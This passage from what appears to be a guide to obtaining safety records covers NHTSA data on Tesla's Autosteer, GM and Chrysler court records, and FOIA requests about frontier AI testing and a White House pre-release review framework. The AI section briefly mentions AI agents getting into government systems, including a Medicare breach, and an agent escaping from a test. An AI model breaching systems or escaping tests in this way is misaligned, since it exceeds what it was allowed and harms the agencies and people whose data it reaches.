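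The Post argued that Tesla drivers can already see some of this data in their phone apps or on the car's screen. The judge thought that seeing the data for one car was different from having it for thousands. The judge also gave weight to NHTSA's history of granting Tesla's confidentiality requests, because the company had come to rely on it. An agency that routinely grants such requests can therefore make it harder for others to obtain records later.

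The question of Tesla's operating conditions remained open, and the Post did better on two other points, at least for now:

- NHTSA hadn't justified its redactions of data from other manufacturers.
- It had withheld exact crash locations to protect privacy, but the judge thought the privacy interest was slight and wanted more information before deciding.

The test depends on how the particular company treats its information, not on what the rest of the industry does. Other car makers' openness, which Electrek documented, therefore mainly shows that they would struggle to claim that their crash narratives are secret. Tesla has a stronger claim because it has hidden nearly all of its narratives.

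However, a company can weaken its claim that records are confidential by publishing similar information. Someone requesting a crash narrative can now cite the robotaxi narratives that Tesla released two months after the ruling, though Tesla would probably answer that it treats its customers' cars differently. Before filing, a watchdog should search for similar information in the company's blog posts, court filings and investor reports. It should also check whether the government warned on its form that the answers would be public, as it does for most fields under the Standing General Order.

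### Tesla's 40% drop in crashes

Whitfield got his data before *Argus Leader*, under the old test. His case shows what an outsider can do with a regulator's raw numbers.

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged drove under a tractor-trailer crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. Its report added that Teslas' crash rate had "dropped by almost 40 percent" after the installation of Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers the car. Elon Musk quoted the sentence on Twitter that day. Tesla repeated the finding in 2018, after a Model X with Autopilot engaged hit a highway barrier in California and its driver died.

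NHTSA published the two crash rates but not the number of crashes or miles behind them, so outsiders couldn't check the result. When Whitfield asked for the data, the agency refused, saying that release was likely to cause Tesla substantial competitive harm. A judge found this unpersuasive in September 2018. The government released the spreadsheet on November 27, 641 days after his request and before a final judgment. Tesla didn't publicly object.

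NHTSA counted the crashes in which an air bag went off and divided them by the miles driven. The rate fell 39%, from 1.33 crashes per million miles before Autosteer (86 crashes in 64.8 million miles) to 0.81 afterwards (192 crashes in 235.9 million miles).

To divide the miles correctly, NHTSA needed each car's odometer reading at installation. For many cars, Tesla had instead supplied the last reading before installation and the first one after it. If those readings were 2,000 and 7,000 miles, for example, NHTSA counted 2,000 miles as "before" and everything past 7,000 as "after", and ignored the 5,000 in between. If the earlier reading was missing, NHTSA counted no miles before installation but still counted the crashes.

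This table gives NHTSA's figures for the four main groups of cars in Whitfield's report:

| Mileage records | Cars | Crashes before | Million miles before | Crashes after | Million miles after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact reading at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Readings on either side, with a gap | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| First reading after installation only | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
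| No reading before or after installation | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

(Another 135 cars had other problems. For 11 of them, NHTSA's method produced a negative number of miles.)

For the last two groups, NHTSA counted 18 crashes but no miles driven before Autosteer, which made driving without Autosteer look more dangerous than it was. Leaving out both groups shrinks the overall drop in the crash rate from 39% to about 11%.

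Cars in the second group drove about 59 million miles between the two readings, 2.6 times as many as NHTSA counted before installation, and the data don't show how many of those miles came before Autosteer was installed. The group's crash rate after installation rose by about 60% if they all came before, fell by more than three-quarters if they all came afterwards, and fell by about 30% if they were split evenly. Whitfield found that the uncounted miles were concentrated among cars with very few counted miles before installation, which suggests that many of them belonged in that period.

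Only the first group, 13% of the cars, had complete records. Its crash rate rose 59% after Autosteer was installed, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Whitfield also ran a statistical model that adjusted for the distance each car had driven, and estimated that the odds of an air bag crash were about 2.4 times as high after installation (95% confidence interval 1.57 to 3.8).

### What the reanalysis can't establish

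Replacing "Autosteer cut crashes by 40%" with "Autosteer raised crashes by 59%" would be a mistake. The 5,714 cars weren't a random sample, and nobody knows why their records were complete when the others' weren't. In the model, cars that drove further were also less likely to have had a crash, which is strange. Whitfield thought this might mean that even the best records were unreliable, but crashed cars may also have been driven less because they spent time in the repair shop.

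The spreadsheet also didn't show whether Autosteer was on during any crash. NHTSA had compared all driving before installation with all driving afterwards. Tesla had introduced automatic emergency braking and collision warnings before Autosteer, so some of the earlier miles came from cars without those features. A car wrecked before Autosteer became available couldn't appear in the data. A better study would have included similar Teslas that never got Autopilot, but NHTSA hadn't asked for data on them.

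The Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurers' research group, found a less dramatic effect in insurance records. Model S cars with Autopilot enabled had 13% fewer collision claims, but the institute found no statistically significant effect on claims for injuries or damage to other people's property.

NHTSA had already backed away from its finding in May 2018, when it called the comparison "cursory" and said it hadn't assessed whether Autosteer worked or was in use during the crashes, according to Insurance Journal (2019). After Whitfield published, the agency said only that it was reviewing his report with interest.

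Tesla replied that the data covered about 1% of the miles its cars had by then driven on Autopilot, and that NHTSA had found no defect. The small share of miles is a fair reason not to judge the 2019 system by Whitfield's figures, especially since Tesla had changed the hardware in October 2016. But it doesn't defend the 40% claim, which came from the same data. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, blamed an overworked agency for a rough calculation that became more important than anyone intended.

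Whitfield couldn't establish whether Autosteer made driving safer, but he showed that NHTSA didn't know either. When a regulator publishes a reassuring statistic, a watchdog should ask for the data behind it while people still remember the claim.

### NHTSA's record, and the time and cost of a suit

In March 2019 the non-profit news organisation FairWarning counted 12 lawsuits since 2007 that sought records from NHTSA, three of which were still pending. *Dubious record for highway safety agency in public information lawsuits* (Wolfe, 2019) reported that the other nine had all ended with a ruling or settlement that made the agency produce records. Whitfield and Sean Kane, the president of Safety Research & Strategies, had filed seven of those nine.

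That is a remarkable record, since the government usually wins FOIA cases. But the requesters may not have got everything they wanted, because a settlement may cover only some of the records. Experienced researchers with good lawyers also brought most of the cases. FairWarning finished its count three months before *Argus Leader*, and since that decision NHTSA no longer has to prove substantial competitive harm, the claim that Whitfield beat. A watchdog therefore shouldn't expect the same odds today.

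Even then, NHTSA was taking longer to process requests and denying a larger share of them. From 2012 to 2017, the number of new FOIA requests it received rose from 231 to 337 a year, while its FOIA staff grew from about five to six. The average age of pending complex requests rose from 58 days to 440. In 2017 it denied 51% of requests in full, up from 36%.

Lawsuits involving car companies' records have generally taken two years or more:

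| Records | Start | Result | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air bag designs | Request in January 1999 | Appeals court upheld secrecy in March 2001 | 26 months |
| Early warning data | Suit in 2004 | Appeals court ruled for Public Citizen in July 2008 | About 4 years |
| Car company bankruptcies | Suit in 2011 | Court ruled on the remaining documents in September 2015 | About 4 years |
| Autosteer data | Request in February 2017 | Government released the spreadsheet in November 2018 | 21 months |
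| Tesla crash reports | Suit in 2024 | Partial ruling in March 2026 | About 2 years |

Sometimes filing a suit is enough to make an agency act faster. In another 2026 case in FOIA Advisor's digest, the Interior Department had produced nothing for any of nine requests until the requester sued, and then it suddenly sped up.

The court's filing fee is only about $400, so nearly all the expense is for lawyers. Kane's firm recovered $49,493.10 in fees and costs from its NHTSA cases over about a decade, according to Justice Department reports that FairWarning examined. A single hard-fought case can cost more than that. In the Interior case, the judge awarded over $21,000 for just one brief in the fee dispute.

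A requester who sues can't count on recovering its legal fees. In March 2026, a judge denied fees to a requester whose records arrived two years late, finding that the timing of the release was due to slow processing, not the lawsuit. Another requester valued its fees at $50,000 in settlement talks, then asked the court for more than twice as much. The judge in that case found its billing records unreliable and awarded nothing. A watchdog should find a lawyer willing to work free or for whatever the court awards, keep careful records of the lawyer's hours, and document every missed deadline and unanswered email as evidence that the agency acted only because of the suit.

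## Requesting government records about frontier AI

A watchdog suing NHTSA knows roughly what the agency has, because published rules list what car makers must send it. No federal agency collects reports of frontier AI incidents in the same way. But several agencies have useful records because they test models, sign agreements with developers, send them orders, or run websites that AI agents have got into.

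### What federal agencies hold

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit inside NIST, probably has the most safety evidence. It made its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, when it was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It has since made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, CIO Dive reports. CAISI can evaluate these companies' models before and after release, so its files should include test results as well as its agreements and correspondence with the five developers.

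In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations, according to *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an article on a minor site, The Standing, that cites a *Wall Street Journal* report. If so, FOIA matters more, because people can request an agency's records even if it didn't plan to publish them.

Watchdogs could also request records from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. On June 12, 2026, BIS sent Anthropic a directive that led within 90 minutes to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. BIS lifted the controls on June 30. The directive is easy to request because its date, sender and recipient are known, but BIS might answer that export control law makes some of its licensing information secret.

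Agencies that an AI agent has affected should have the developer's notice, along with their own server logs and emails. The State Department is one such agency, because of Anthropic's visa applications. These agencies may be the best source of incident records, since the developer did not write their logs and emails.

FOIA also covers some offices close to the president. Courts look at whether an office has real authority of its own or only advises the president. The White House budget office (OMB), the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cybersecurity policy, all accept FOIA requests. FOIA does not cover the White House Office, where the president's closest aides work, and ONCD states on its *FOIA and Legal* page that it won't process requests for that office's records. A watchdog that wants something those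 aides wrote can request it from an agency that received a copy.

### The request for the White House framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, has provided the clearest test so far of using FOIA to obtain records about frontier AI. It sought the government's rules for reviewing new AI models before release.

An executive order of June 2, 2026 called for these rules as a voluntary framework. Developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a powerful new model, and "trusted partners" would then get it before the general public. The order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, but taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, according to an analysis on the legal news site Mondaq.

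On August 3 an unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework was finished but that the White House would not release it. The official said that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as quoted in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that several technology companies went to Washington on August 4 to review the framework.

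On August 7, Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Treasury. It asked for the framework's full text, its legal basis and the companies involved. It also asked for the terms, legal basis and participating companies of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse launched in July in which the government and AI companies share and fix software vulnerabilities.

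The group asked for expedited processing, which obliges an agency to decide within ten calendar days whether to speed up the request. The replies were poor, as El-Mallawany, the lawyer who filed the requests, recounts in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026):

- ONCD replied on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". It didn't rule on expedition, and didn't answer an appeal sent the next day.
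- OSTP replied that it couldn't accept a request sent as an attachment. El-Mallawany pasted the text into an email on August 25.
- BIS and the Treasury had not even acknowledged the requests by September 1.

The *Office of the National Cyber Director Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) lists a backlog of 144 overdue requests for April to June, the third quarter of the fiscal year. But ONCD processed 110 requests that quarter and received only 13, so it was catching up.

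Protect Democracy sued on September 1, three days before the ordinary 20 working days ran out. It could do so because FOIA lets a requester go to court when an agency misses the ten-day deadline for deciding whether to expedite a request. Because of the formality about attachments, El-Mallawany counted ONCD, BIS and the Treasury as more than a week late, but not OSTP.

The group also asked for a preliminary injunction, an early court order, that would make the agencies finish searching by September 15 and produce the records, with a Vaughn index of anything withheld, by September 30 (Protect Democracy, 2026). To show urgency, the group argued that legal protections GOLD EAGLE relied on would expire on September 30 unless Congress renewed them, and that new models were already passing through the secret review (Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026)). It added sworn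 statements from outsiders, including Josh Becker, a California state senator. This is sensible because a judge is more likely to see urgency when someone has to make a decision by a known date.

On September 15 the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four items:

1. the framework's text
2. records given to AI companies that set out the terms of GOLD EAGLE
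3. documents identifying the trusted partners
4. records identifying the legal authority for both programs.

The government answered for all four agencies on October 30. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the government withheld the records despite a September agreement. When ONCD proposed its first FOIA rules in March, it affirmed its commitment to "the fullest possible disclosure of records to the public" (ONCD's *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act*, 2026).

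The lawsuit produced a formal answer in 12 weeks. The Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete even a simple request in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*.

### What the index revealed

The letter came with a Vaughn index, which Protect Democracy posted online and Bot Mutiny summarised:

| Record | Number | Pages | Date (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
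| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a Word document | 1 | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 1 | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| Emails, and one Commerce Department letter, telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access to a model | 28 | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The framework is a separate seven-page document with a title and a date, so anyone can now request it by name. The first message about trusted partners went out on June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so the government was deciding who could use new models before it had finished writing the rules.

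In the index, the government justified withholding the messages by explaining that it derived the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that ONCD had received. This suggests that developers propose their own customers and officials choose among them. If so, a company that isn't already a customer of a big AI lab may be unable to become a trusted partner.

The index lists only one record on the government's legal authority, a draft of the executive order written nine days before the president signed the final version. Either the four agencies have no separate legal memo, or they didn't search where one would be. The index also lists nothing on the terms of GOLD EAGLE. The Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon helped launch that program but weren't part of the request, so they are the obvious agencies to ask next.

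### How to contest the government's grounds

Bot Mutiny, writing on November 6, had found no court ruling on the exemptions. Some of them look much stronger than others.

Exemption 1, for classified information, would be the hardest to overcome if the government followed its own procedures. Judges rarely overrule officials on what would damage national security. Protect Democracy argued in its memorandum that the June order classified only the benchmarks for deciding which models to review, not the framework. That reading is fair, but the order doesn't stop an agency from classifying the framework later.

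The timing provides a stronger argument against the government's claim. An official called the framework unclassified on August 3, and the government claimed Exemption 1 in October. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, an agency may classify a document after someone requests it, but only with the personal involvement or direction of its head, deputy head or a designated senior official. Protect Democracy can therefore ask who classified the framework, when, and at what level. The level is unclear from the letter, which uses the phrase "grave damage", because the order requires "serious damage" for secret documents and "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret ones. The claim would also be harder to defend if the company staff who read the framework had no security clearances.

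Exemption 3 looks like the weakest claim. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to warn the government about hacking. The Act protects two kinds of information from FOIA:

- "cyber threat indicators", such as the details of a software flaw or a method of attack
- "defensive measures", such as a technique for detecting or blocking an attack.

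The statute cites section 552(b)(3), so it meets the formal test for an Exemption 3 statute. But it protects the information it covers only when someone has shared that information with the federal government. Officials wrote the framework and gave it to companies. Neither a procedure for reviewing AI models nor a customer's name describes a flaw or blocks an attack.

The government might reply that the framework or the emails mention particular weaknesses that companies reported. It could then black out those passages and release the rest. A requester should ask the government to identify the provision it relies on, the indicator or measure in each record, and who supplied that indicator or measure. The Justice Department keeps a table of Exemption 3 statutes and related court cases, where requesters can quickly look for rulings on a particular law.

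Waiting for the 2015 Act to expire wouldn't help, because it continues to protect information that companies shared while it was in force, and every record in the index dates from before September 30.

Exemption 4 is a more convincing reason to withhold the names of the trusted partners. Companies commonly keep customer lists secret, and since *Argus Leader* that practice weighs heavily in favor of withholding them. Secrecy may also improve security, because a list of firms with early access to a powerful model would be useful to anyone trying to steal it.

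Still, the government's decision to approve a company isn't information that an AI lab submitted. The government will say that releasing the approved names would reveal part of the lab's list, which is probably true. Protect Democracy could respond by finding partners that have announced their own status. Some may have, since The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as one of the most sought-after privileges in American business. Protect Democracy could also ask for the number of partners and the model each email concerned, with the names removed. Arguing that the public deserves to know who got special treatment won't defeat Exemption 4, because the public interest isn't balanced against a company's under that exemption.

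Exemption 5 covers internal discussions, legal advice and communications with the president. It is a strong basis for withholding the draft order, but it applies to the framework only if the framework is still a draft or is part of the president's own decision-making.

The evidence on whether the framework was final is mixed. An official called it complete, but Forlini described the companies as reviewing "the current draft", and the administration's defenders mentioned its "evolving nature", according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). If agencies now apply the framework, Protect Democracy can argue that it is working law, the courts' term for rules that an agency uses and can't withhold as mere discussion, though the government may answer that a voluntary framework isn't law. Sharing the framework with companies also undermines the claim that it was an internal document.

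Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, filed a separate FOIA request for the framework. Hammond argued that ONCD and the other agencies have no executive privilege, which is a slight overstatement because the presidential communications privilege can cover a document in an agency's files. But in 2013 a federal judge ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because the government had distributed it widely among agencies. That directive was unclassified, so the ruling helps Protect Democracy only if the group can also overcome Exemption 1, which covers classified information.

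Courts often let agencies withhold only parts of such documents. In a case over a report written under a 2017 executive order on vetting immigrants, the judge ruled partly for the government, letting it withhold some portions under Exemption 5 (Justia's *Council on American-Islamic Relations*). Protect Democracy challenged a federal department's index in a suit dating from 2017. The judge found that the department's explanations weren't detailed enough to show whether its redactions were lawful, and demanded more detail. The department then released 12 records with narrower redactions.

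Even if Protect Democracy won its lawsuit outright, it would get no safety data, such as how a model performed in a test or what an agent did after escaping from one. Protect Democracy is asking for the framework, the framework's legal basis and the names of the companies, and it says in its complaint that it is not seeking the classified benchmarks.

### Requests for evaluations and incident records

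Other published FOIA requests about AI have mostly concerned what the government itself says or does. In March 2025 Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative legal group, asked NIST for messages between its AI Safety Institute and members of the institute's outside consortium that contained words such as "misinformation". A veterans' news site, The War Horse, has sued the Defense Department over records of how senior military officials use AI tools (Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records*, 2026).

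Public Citizen came closer to safety evidence. On July 14, 2026 it asked OMB for records about the federal government's use of Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. Public Citizen's *FOIA Request Seeks OMB Records on Grok AI's Use* (2026) covers:

- final compliance decisions and completed reviews, including those on cybersecurity, privacy and civil rights
- final guidance on agencies' use of Grok
- OMB's role in approving its purchase or use
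- messages passing on OMB's final decisions to five other parts of the government
- OMB's correspondence with xAI.

The word "final" recurs because Exemption 5 protects drafts and internal debate much more strongly than finished decisions. Letters to and from xAI are also hard to describe as internal. Public Citizen asked OMB not to black out passages as "non-responsive", which agencies sometimes do when part of a document concerns another subject.

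The date range was chosen less carefully. It starts on January 1, 2023, months before xAI released Grok. The request also asks for all correspondence with xAI, which could include routine emails about meetings. OMB had 20 working days to respond, which ended on August 11. Public Citizen's web page doesn't list an outcome.

A request to CAISI could use the same approach, starting with its agreements with the five developers. The agreements should show what the companies promised to hand over and what CAISI promised to keep secret, and may also explain a later refusal to release records. If NIST signed them under the federal law on cooperative research, it can keep some of the results confidential for up to five years.

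The next thing to request is a finished evaluation. CAISI can't easily apply Exemption 4 to scores from tests it ran itself, unless the scores would reveal something the developer supplied in confidence. Evaluations of openly available models are the best place to start, because anyone can download those models and CAISI may not have needed confidential information from their developers. CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, which makes it harder to argue that such reports are always too sensitive to release.

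For records about an incident, a watchdog should ask the affected agency for the developer's first notice and the agency's reply. It should request the server logs separately, because they are more likely to contain security details and a dispute over them could delay the other two documents.

### Asking other governments

A developer may have told several governments about the same incident, and their records laws differ in ways that matter.

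| | Who can ask | Usual first deadline | Can the public interest outweigh a company's commercial interests? | Review outside the courts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Anyone | 20 working days | No, under Exemption 4 | Federal mediators, who can't order release |
| European Commission | EU citizens and residents, and others under the Commission's own rules | 15 working days | Yes | European Ombudsman, who can't order release |
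| United Kingdom | Anyone | 20 working days | Yes, though information given in confidence has a stricter test | Information Commissioner, who can order release |
| Australia | Anyone | 30 days | For some business information, but not trade secrets | Information Commissioner, who can order release |

If the European Commission refuses a request, the requester has 15 working days to ask it to reconsider. The requester can then sue or, if based in the EU, complain to the European Ombudsman. A partner based in the EU is therefore useful even when the Commission accepts a request from abroad.

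The AI Act's confidentiality rule doesn't repeal the 2001 regulation on access to documents, so the Commission would have to apply both, and a good argument about the public interest could affect its decision. In 2018 the American non-profit Public.Resource.Org and an Irish partner, Right to Know, asked for four technical standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests. More than five years later, in March 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest came first, because the standards formed part of EU law and people must be able to read the law. The ruling would help someone seeking the rules for testing AI models more than someone seeking an incident report.

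In Britain, the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so requests go to the department. In 2025, *New Scientist* used the UK's Freedom of Information Act to get some of the technology secretary's ChatGPT conversations from the department. Test results would be harder to get. The Act fully exempts information that comes from or relates to the intelligence agencies, which could include work done with GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. A developer could also object that it gave the institute access in confidence.

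Narrow requests are safer in Britain, because a central government department can refuse a request if finding the material would cost more than £600, which the rules treat as 24 hours of work. A request for "all evaluations of OpenAI models" might exceed that limit, but a request for the date and title of each evaluation completed in a given quarter shouldn't.

In Australia, watchdogs could request OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach, which it sent to a general public inbox. The agency that received the email should still have it, along with any reply and a record of when staff first read it. Services Australia, which administers Medicare, may have the technical findings.

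The agency could withhold details of the weakness that let the agent in, or anything that would harm a police or security investigation. It might also have to consult OpenAI, which would take more time. But a company that sends an unsolicited notice to a public inbox will struggle to show that it shared the information in confidence. Revealing what the notice said and how long it went unread would not help a hacker, and Australians have an interest in knowing both.

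### Writing a request that is likely to survive

Protect Democracy's request produced no documents, even though it was short and precise. Careful drafting prevents avoidable delays and makes a weak refusal easier to challenge, but it can't overcome a valid classification.

1. **Choose the agency that has the record.** Check whether it wants requests through a website, by email or as plain text, and keep the acknowledgement.
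2. **Name the record.** Use its title, author and recipient if you know them. Otherwise describe one document that a member of staff could recognise.
3. **Give a date range.** A few weeks around an incident or a model's release is usually enough.
4. **Ask for final versions and outside correspondence.** Request drafts separately, if at all.
5. **Say what you don't need.** Leave out classified benchmarks, source code, attack instructions and the names of junior staff.
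6. **List the parts that the agency can separate.** These might include the model's name, the date, the type of harm, the number of systems affected and the conclusions.
7. **Ask for an index of anything withheld.** It should name the statute behind any Exemption 3 claim and the date of any classification.
8. **Explain the urgency.** Name the vote, deadline or model release that the records could inform, and ask for a fee waiver.

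A request to CAISI might read:

> Please send the final report of any evaluation of GPT-6 Astra that CAISI completed between July 1 and September 30, 2026, and the letter or email in which CAISI sent the results to OpenAI. This request does not cover classified benchmarks, source code or instructions for carrying out an attack. If part of a record is exempt, please release the rest, including the test dates, the types of risk tested and the conclusions, and list what you withheld and explain why.

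## Opening the files of lawsuits

Someone who sues OpenAI can demand its internal emails, test results and logs during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other the evidence it asks for. This can include records that OpenAI never sent to the government, which a FOIA request to CAISI can't produce. Discovery helped expose a General Motors ignition switch linked to more than a hundred deaths. But a watchdog that isn't a party to a case usually sees very little of what the two sides exchange.

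### Why outsiders rarely see the evidence

In an American civil suit, each side can send the other written questions, demand documents, and question witnesses under oath in recorded sessions called depositions. A company can object that a request is irrelevant or too burdensome, but it can't refuse just because the answer would embarrass it.

Judges protect trade secrets with a protective order, which limits who may read the documents. The two sides often agree on the wording, and each marks its own documents "confidential". Most of these documents never reach the court's files, because federal rules allow lawyers to file discovery material only when they use it in the case. If lawyers attach a confidential document to a motion, they ask the judge to seal it.

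Most suits settle. A settlement may require the injured person to keep quiet and the lawyers to return or destroy the company's documents, so the next victim's lawyer has to start again. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ninth Circuit Hands Safety Advocates Victory Over Chrysler* describes the resulting cycle, in which more people get hurt, sue and settle, and courts seal more records.

### The GM ignition switch

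Brooke Melton died in 2010 when she crashed her 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt in Georgia. The Cobalt's key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. Her parents sued GM, and their lawyer, Lance Cooper, brought in Mark Hood of McSwain Engineering.

Hood compared the original switch with a new replacement from GM. The plunger and spring that hold the key in place were about 1.6 millimetres longer in total in the newer switch, according to NBC News' *GM Changed Ignition Part Without Telling Drivers, Regulators*. Slides by McSwain Engineering (2014) show that the newer switch took almost twice as much torque to turn out of "run", 17.57 newton-centimetres against 9.24. GM had apparently changed the part without changing its number, so nobody could use the part number to tell a weak switch from a strong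 one.

Cooper could then question GM's staff under oath. Raymond DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, denied changing it. A GM chronology published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) lists the approval of a new plunger and spring on April 26, 2006, with no new part number. DeGiorgio had signed off on that change.

The unchanged part number had misled GM too. One of its investigators noticed that the air bag failures stopped after the 2007 model year and wondered whether the switch had changed, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). DeGiorgio told GM in 2009 that the switch hadn't changed. A few engineers in other departments had received emails describing the new part, Insurance Journal reported, but seem not to have realised what the emails meant. The supplier, Delphi, confirmed the change to GM on October 29, 2013. GM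 began recalling cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 2.6 million.

NHTSA already had a lot of information about these cars. By the end of 2013, GM had reported 2,004 death and injury claims involving them, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*. In a June 2014 letter, the Center for Auto Safety (2014) said the early warning reports had revealed deaths and injuries from the switch as early as 2004. Many of the 2,004 claims probably had nothing to do with the switch, because carmakers must report a claim whatever its cause. The reports didn't show that GM had quietly replaced the part, so requesting them under FOIA wouldn't have revealed the change.

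### What the Valukas report made public

In March 2014 GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His 325-page report came out on June 5, and CNNMoney's *Read the full General Motors Valukas report* credits NHTSA as the source of its copy. The partly redacted public version showed which engineers and committees had looked at the problem and failed to act. Valukas blamed incompetence and delay, not a deliberate cover-up. GM forced out 15 employees, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*.

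A company normally keeps an investigation by its own lawyers secret, so this was an unusually full disclosure. But GM had chosen the investigator and defined the job. The Center for Auto Safety complained that Valukas had ignored the early warning reports and interviewed nobody about the 2001 decision to use the weaker switch when a stronger design was available.

The Meltons sued a second time, and a Georgia judge ordered GM to produce more records. That case also settled. According to GardnerWeb's *Lawyers Say GM Covered Up Ignition-Switch Defect*, Cooper and another lawyer, Jere Beasley, insisted that the new evidence contradicted Valukas, but the evidence was under seal and they wouldn't reveal it. Outsiders therefore couldn't check the claim. In September 2015 GM admitted to federal prosecutors that it had concealed the defect from NHTSA, and agreed to pay $900 million.

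The count of deaths also rose after the report. GM put it at 13 in June 2014, but its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124. The page *Anton valukas gm report earnings*, a poor copy of an encyclopedia article, gives the figure of 124 and adds that the fund rejected more than 90% of claims. The fund was deciding whom to pay, so 124 is not a court's finding or a complete count.

### How to ask a judge to unseal records

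A watchdog doesn't need to have been injured to ask for a sealed court record. In federal court it would normally:

1. Read the docket, the court's public list of filings, to find the sealed entries and the motion each one supports.
2. File a motion to intervene for the limited purpose of opening records.
3. File a motion to unseal that names the entries, and ask for redacted copies if the judge won't release them whole.
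4. Answer the company's reasons for secrecy, usually without having seen the documents.

The most important legal question is often how strong a company's reasons for keeping the files sealed must be, as it was in the Center for Auto Safety's case against Chrysler.

In 2013 owners of Dodge Durangos and Jeep Grand Cherokees sued Chrysler, alleging that the module that distributes electrical power in those cars could make them stall at high speed. The next year they asked for a preliminary injunction that would have made Chrysler warn other owners. Both sides filed supporting documents under seal, and the Center asked to see them.

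Under the appeals court's earlier decisions, a company needed "compelling reasons", backed by specific facts, to seal most court records. It needed only "good cause", a much easier test, to seal records attached to a "non-dispositive" motion, one that doesn't finally decide any part of the case. The trial judge treated the request for an injunction as non-dispositive and kept the documents sealed.

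The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed this in January 2016 in *The Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group, LLC*. The majority held that the stricter test applies whenever a motion is "more than tangentially related to the merits of a case". It saw no sense in letting the public read a document attached to one kind of motion but not the same document attached to another. The owners had asked in both their complaint and the motion for Chrysler to warn people about the defect, so the motion was clearly related closely enough to the merits for the stricter test to apply.

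Judge Sandra Ikuta argued in dissent that the court's precedents had drawn a clear line at dispositive motions, and that "more than tangentially related" gave trial judges nothing definite to apply. She also thought the ruling would make companies fight harder over evidence. Chrysler had handed over 86,000 documents without a dispute because it trusted the protective order.

Her point about cooperation is serious because injured people benefit when companies hand over documents quickly. But the Center's motion concerned only twenty exhibits, and the test still protects trade secrets. The rest of the case suggests she overestimated how much companies would lose.

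### What the Center obtained

When the case went back to the trial judge, Dean Pregerson, Chrysler filed new copies of the exhibits with fewer redactions and stopped trying to hide photographs of parts that any owner could see by opening the car. Pregerson (2017), in *Peter Velasco et al v. Chrysler Group LLC*, then ordered the company to unredact three passages on one page of emails, a sentence giving the owners' theory of the defect, and some headings and citations in the briefs.

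Pregerson let Chrysler keep secret the engineering standards, its methods for testing failed modules, the resulting data and a graph of warranty claims. He accepted that a company can't seal a document merely because it looks bad or might lead to more lawsuits, but thought that competitors could exploit Chrysler's test results. The Center appealed, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against it in *The Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group, LLC* (2018). After nearly four years, the Center had won an important rule for later cases but fairly little information about this defect.

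The rule matters even when a case settles. The owners and Chrysler settled before any final decision. Under the trial judge's approach, that settlement would have ended the Center's chance of a stricter review, as its lawyers at Public Justice pointed out.

A watchdog would probably get similar results in an AI case. A judge might release the date of an incident and emails showing who knew about it, but keep details of an unfixed security flaw or a private testing method under seal. Since several leading developers are based in California, the Ninth Circuit's test will apply to many federal suits against them.

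### Letting evidence reach the regulator

A protective order can prevent a lawyer who finds a dangerous defect from telling the regulator about it. In March 2016 NHTSA published guidance recommending that protective orders and settlements in vehicle cases include a clause that lets the parties give safety information to the agency and other authorities. The Center for Auto Safety commented on the idea in *CAS Comment on NHTSA Access to Information Protected by Confidentiality Agreements*.

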